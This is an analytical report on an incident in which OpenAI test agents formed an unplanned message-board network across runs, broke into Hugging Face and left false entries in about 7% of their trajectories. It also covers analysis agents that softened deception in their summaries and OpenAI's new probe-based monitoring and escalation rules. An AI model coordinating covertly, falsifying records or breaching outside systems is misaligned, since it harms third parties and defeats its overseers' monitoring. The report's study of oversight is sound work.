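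The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the incident. The rest ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The analysis agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and their summaries sometimes made deceptive behaviour sound harmless. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies but are not confident that they would have. Repeating part of the analysis with another developer's model would have reduced the risk of shared blind spots.

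OpenAI also limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour. It could remove any non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some of their editing decisions.

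The independent report's agreed questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or response. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it does not confirm OpenAI's explanation of why the early warnings led to so little. That explanation comes from OpenAI's own investigation, for which the company also hired outside advisers such as the security firm CrowdStrike.

### Whether the records were true

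About 7% of the trajectories contained false entries, so a delegator needs to check a trajectory against evidence the agent could not alter. Wijk and colleagues found only false entries that were small experiments and easy to recognise, but they can't rule out subtler ones.

OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scoring programs and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with false entries in the trajectories that OpenAI gave the investigators, unless its monitors use different records. Neither report settles this, which matters because OpenAI now relies more on monitors that read such records.

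Wijk and colleagues looked for attempts by the agents to manipulate their own reasoning text and found none, and the agents often discussed their experiments openly in it. In this incident, the reasoning was a useful check on the recorded actions. The check would be weaker for agents whose reasoning reveals less, such as GPT-6 Astra.

### What OpenAI changed

In August, OpenAI announced a monitoring system with several stages. Probes read the model's activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. The system covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also covers every use of Astra with tools.

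OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system identifying a problem. If it looks like a serious security violation, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The teams therefore need a reason to continue, whereas on 27 June the staff on duty did not see enough reason to stop a test. The rule will probably interrupt some harmless work, and staff under pressure may learn to dismiss alarms quickly, as people do with permission requests.

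The company estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it watches. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* describes this as a fifth of the total computing, but if the monitoring is added on top of the work, its share is about a sixth.

OpenAI is also adding sensors to its computers and building tools that can stop all tests of one kind at once. New rules for when staff must escalate a problem address unplanned networks most directly, because they will cover unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs. Under these rules, staff would presumably have had to escalate the late-May observation.

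OpenAI claims its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing, though a page would have helped only if someone had then stopped the work. But OpenAI already knew what to look for, as it did when it replayed earlier incidents to test its safeguards. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says it used hindsight to make the monitors in its investigation better at finding this kind of behaviour.

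### What one incident can support

The incident shows that agents can form a network their delegator did not plan, and can keep it going across separate runs. A delegator who relies on isolation therefore needs to monitor the isolation itself. The incident also shows that detecting a problem is not enough if nobody has the duty to act on it.

The incident does not show how often such networks form. OpenAI calls it an outlier, and the conditions were unusual. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it had trained the main model to persist and to work with other agents. Many tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one, which is a good reason to watch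 agents more closely when they have been stuck for a long time.

However, parts of the pattern have appeared elsewhere. OpenAI found that agents had also improvised ways to communicate during training, and Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar message boards among other companies' agents.

One incident also can't show which kind of monitoring works best, because nobody tried the alternatives on the same agents. Researchers could compare them by planting a hidden channel between agents in a closed environment and measuring how soon each kind detects it.

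OpenAI's monitoring of these tests mainly targeted outcomes, with infrastructure alerts as a separate safeguard. Observability was indirect, since those alerts came from the agents' effects on shared systems. The agents' reasoning text was white-box evidence, but no monitor read it at the time. On privacy, OpenAI had full access to the records, while the outside investigators saw what it chose to give them. The topology was one-link, meaning that OpenAI watched each agent without accounting for the others.
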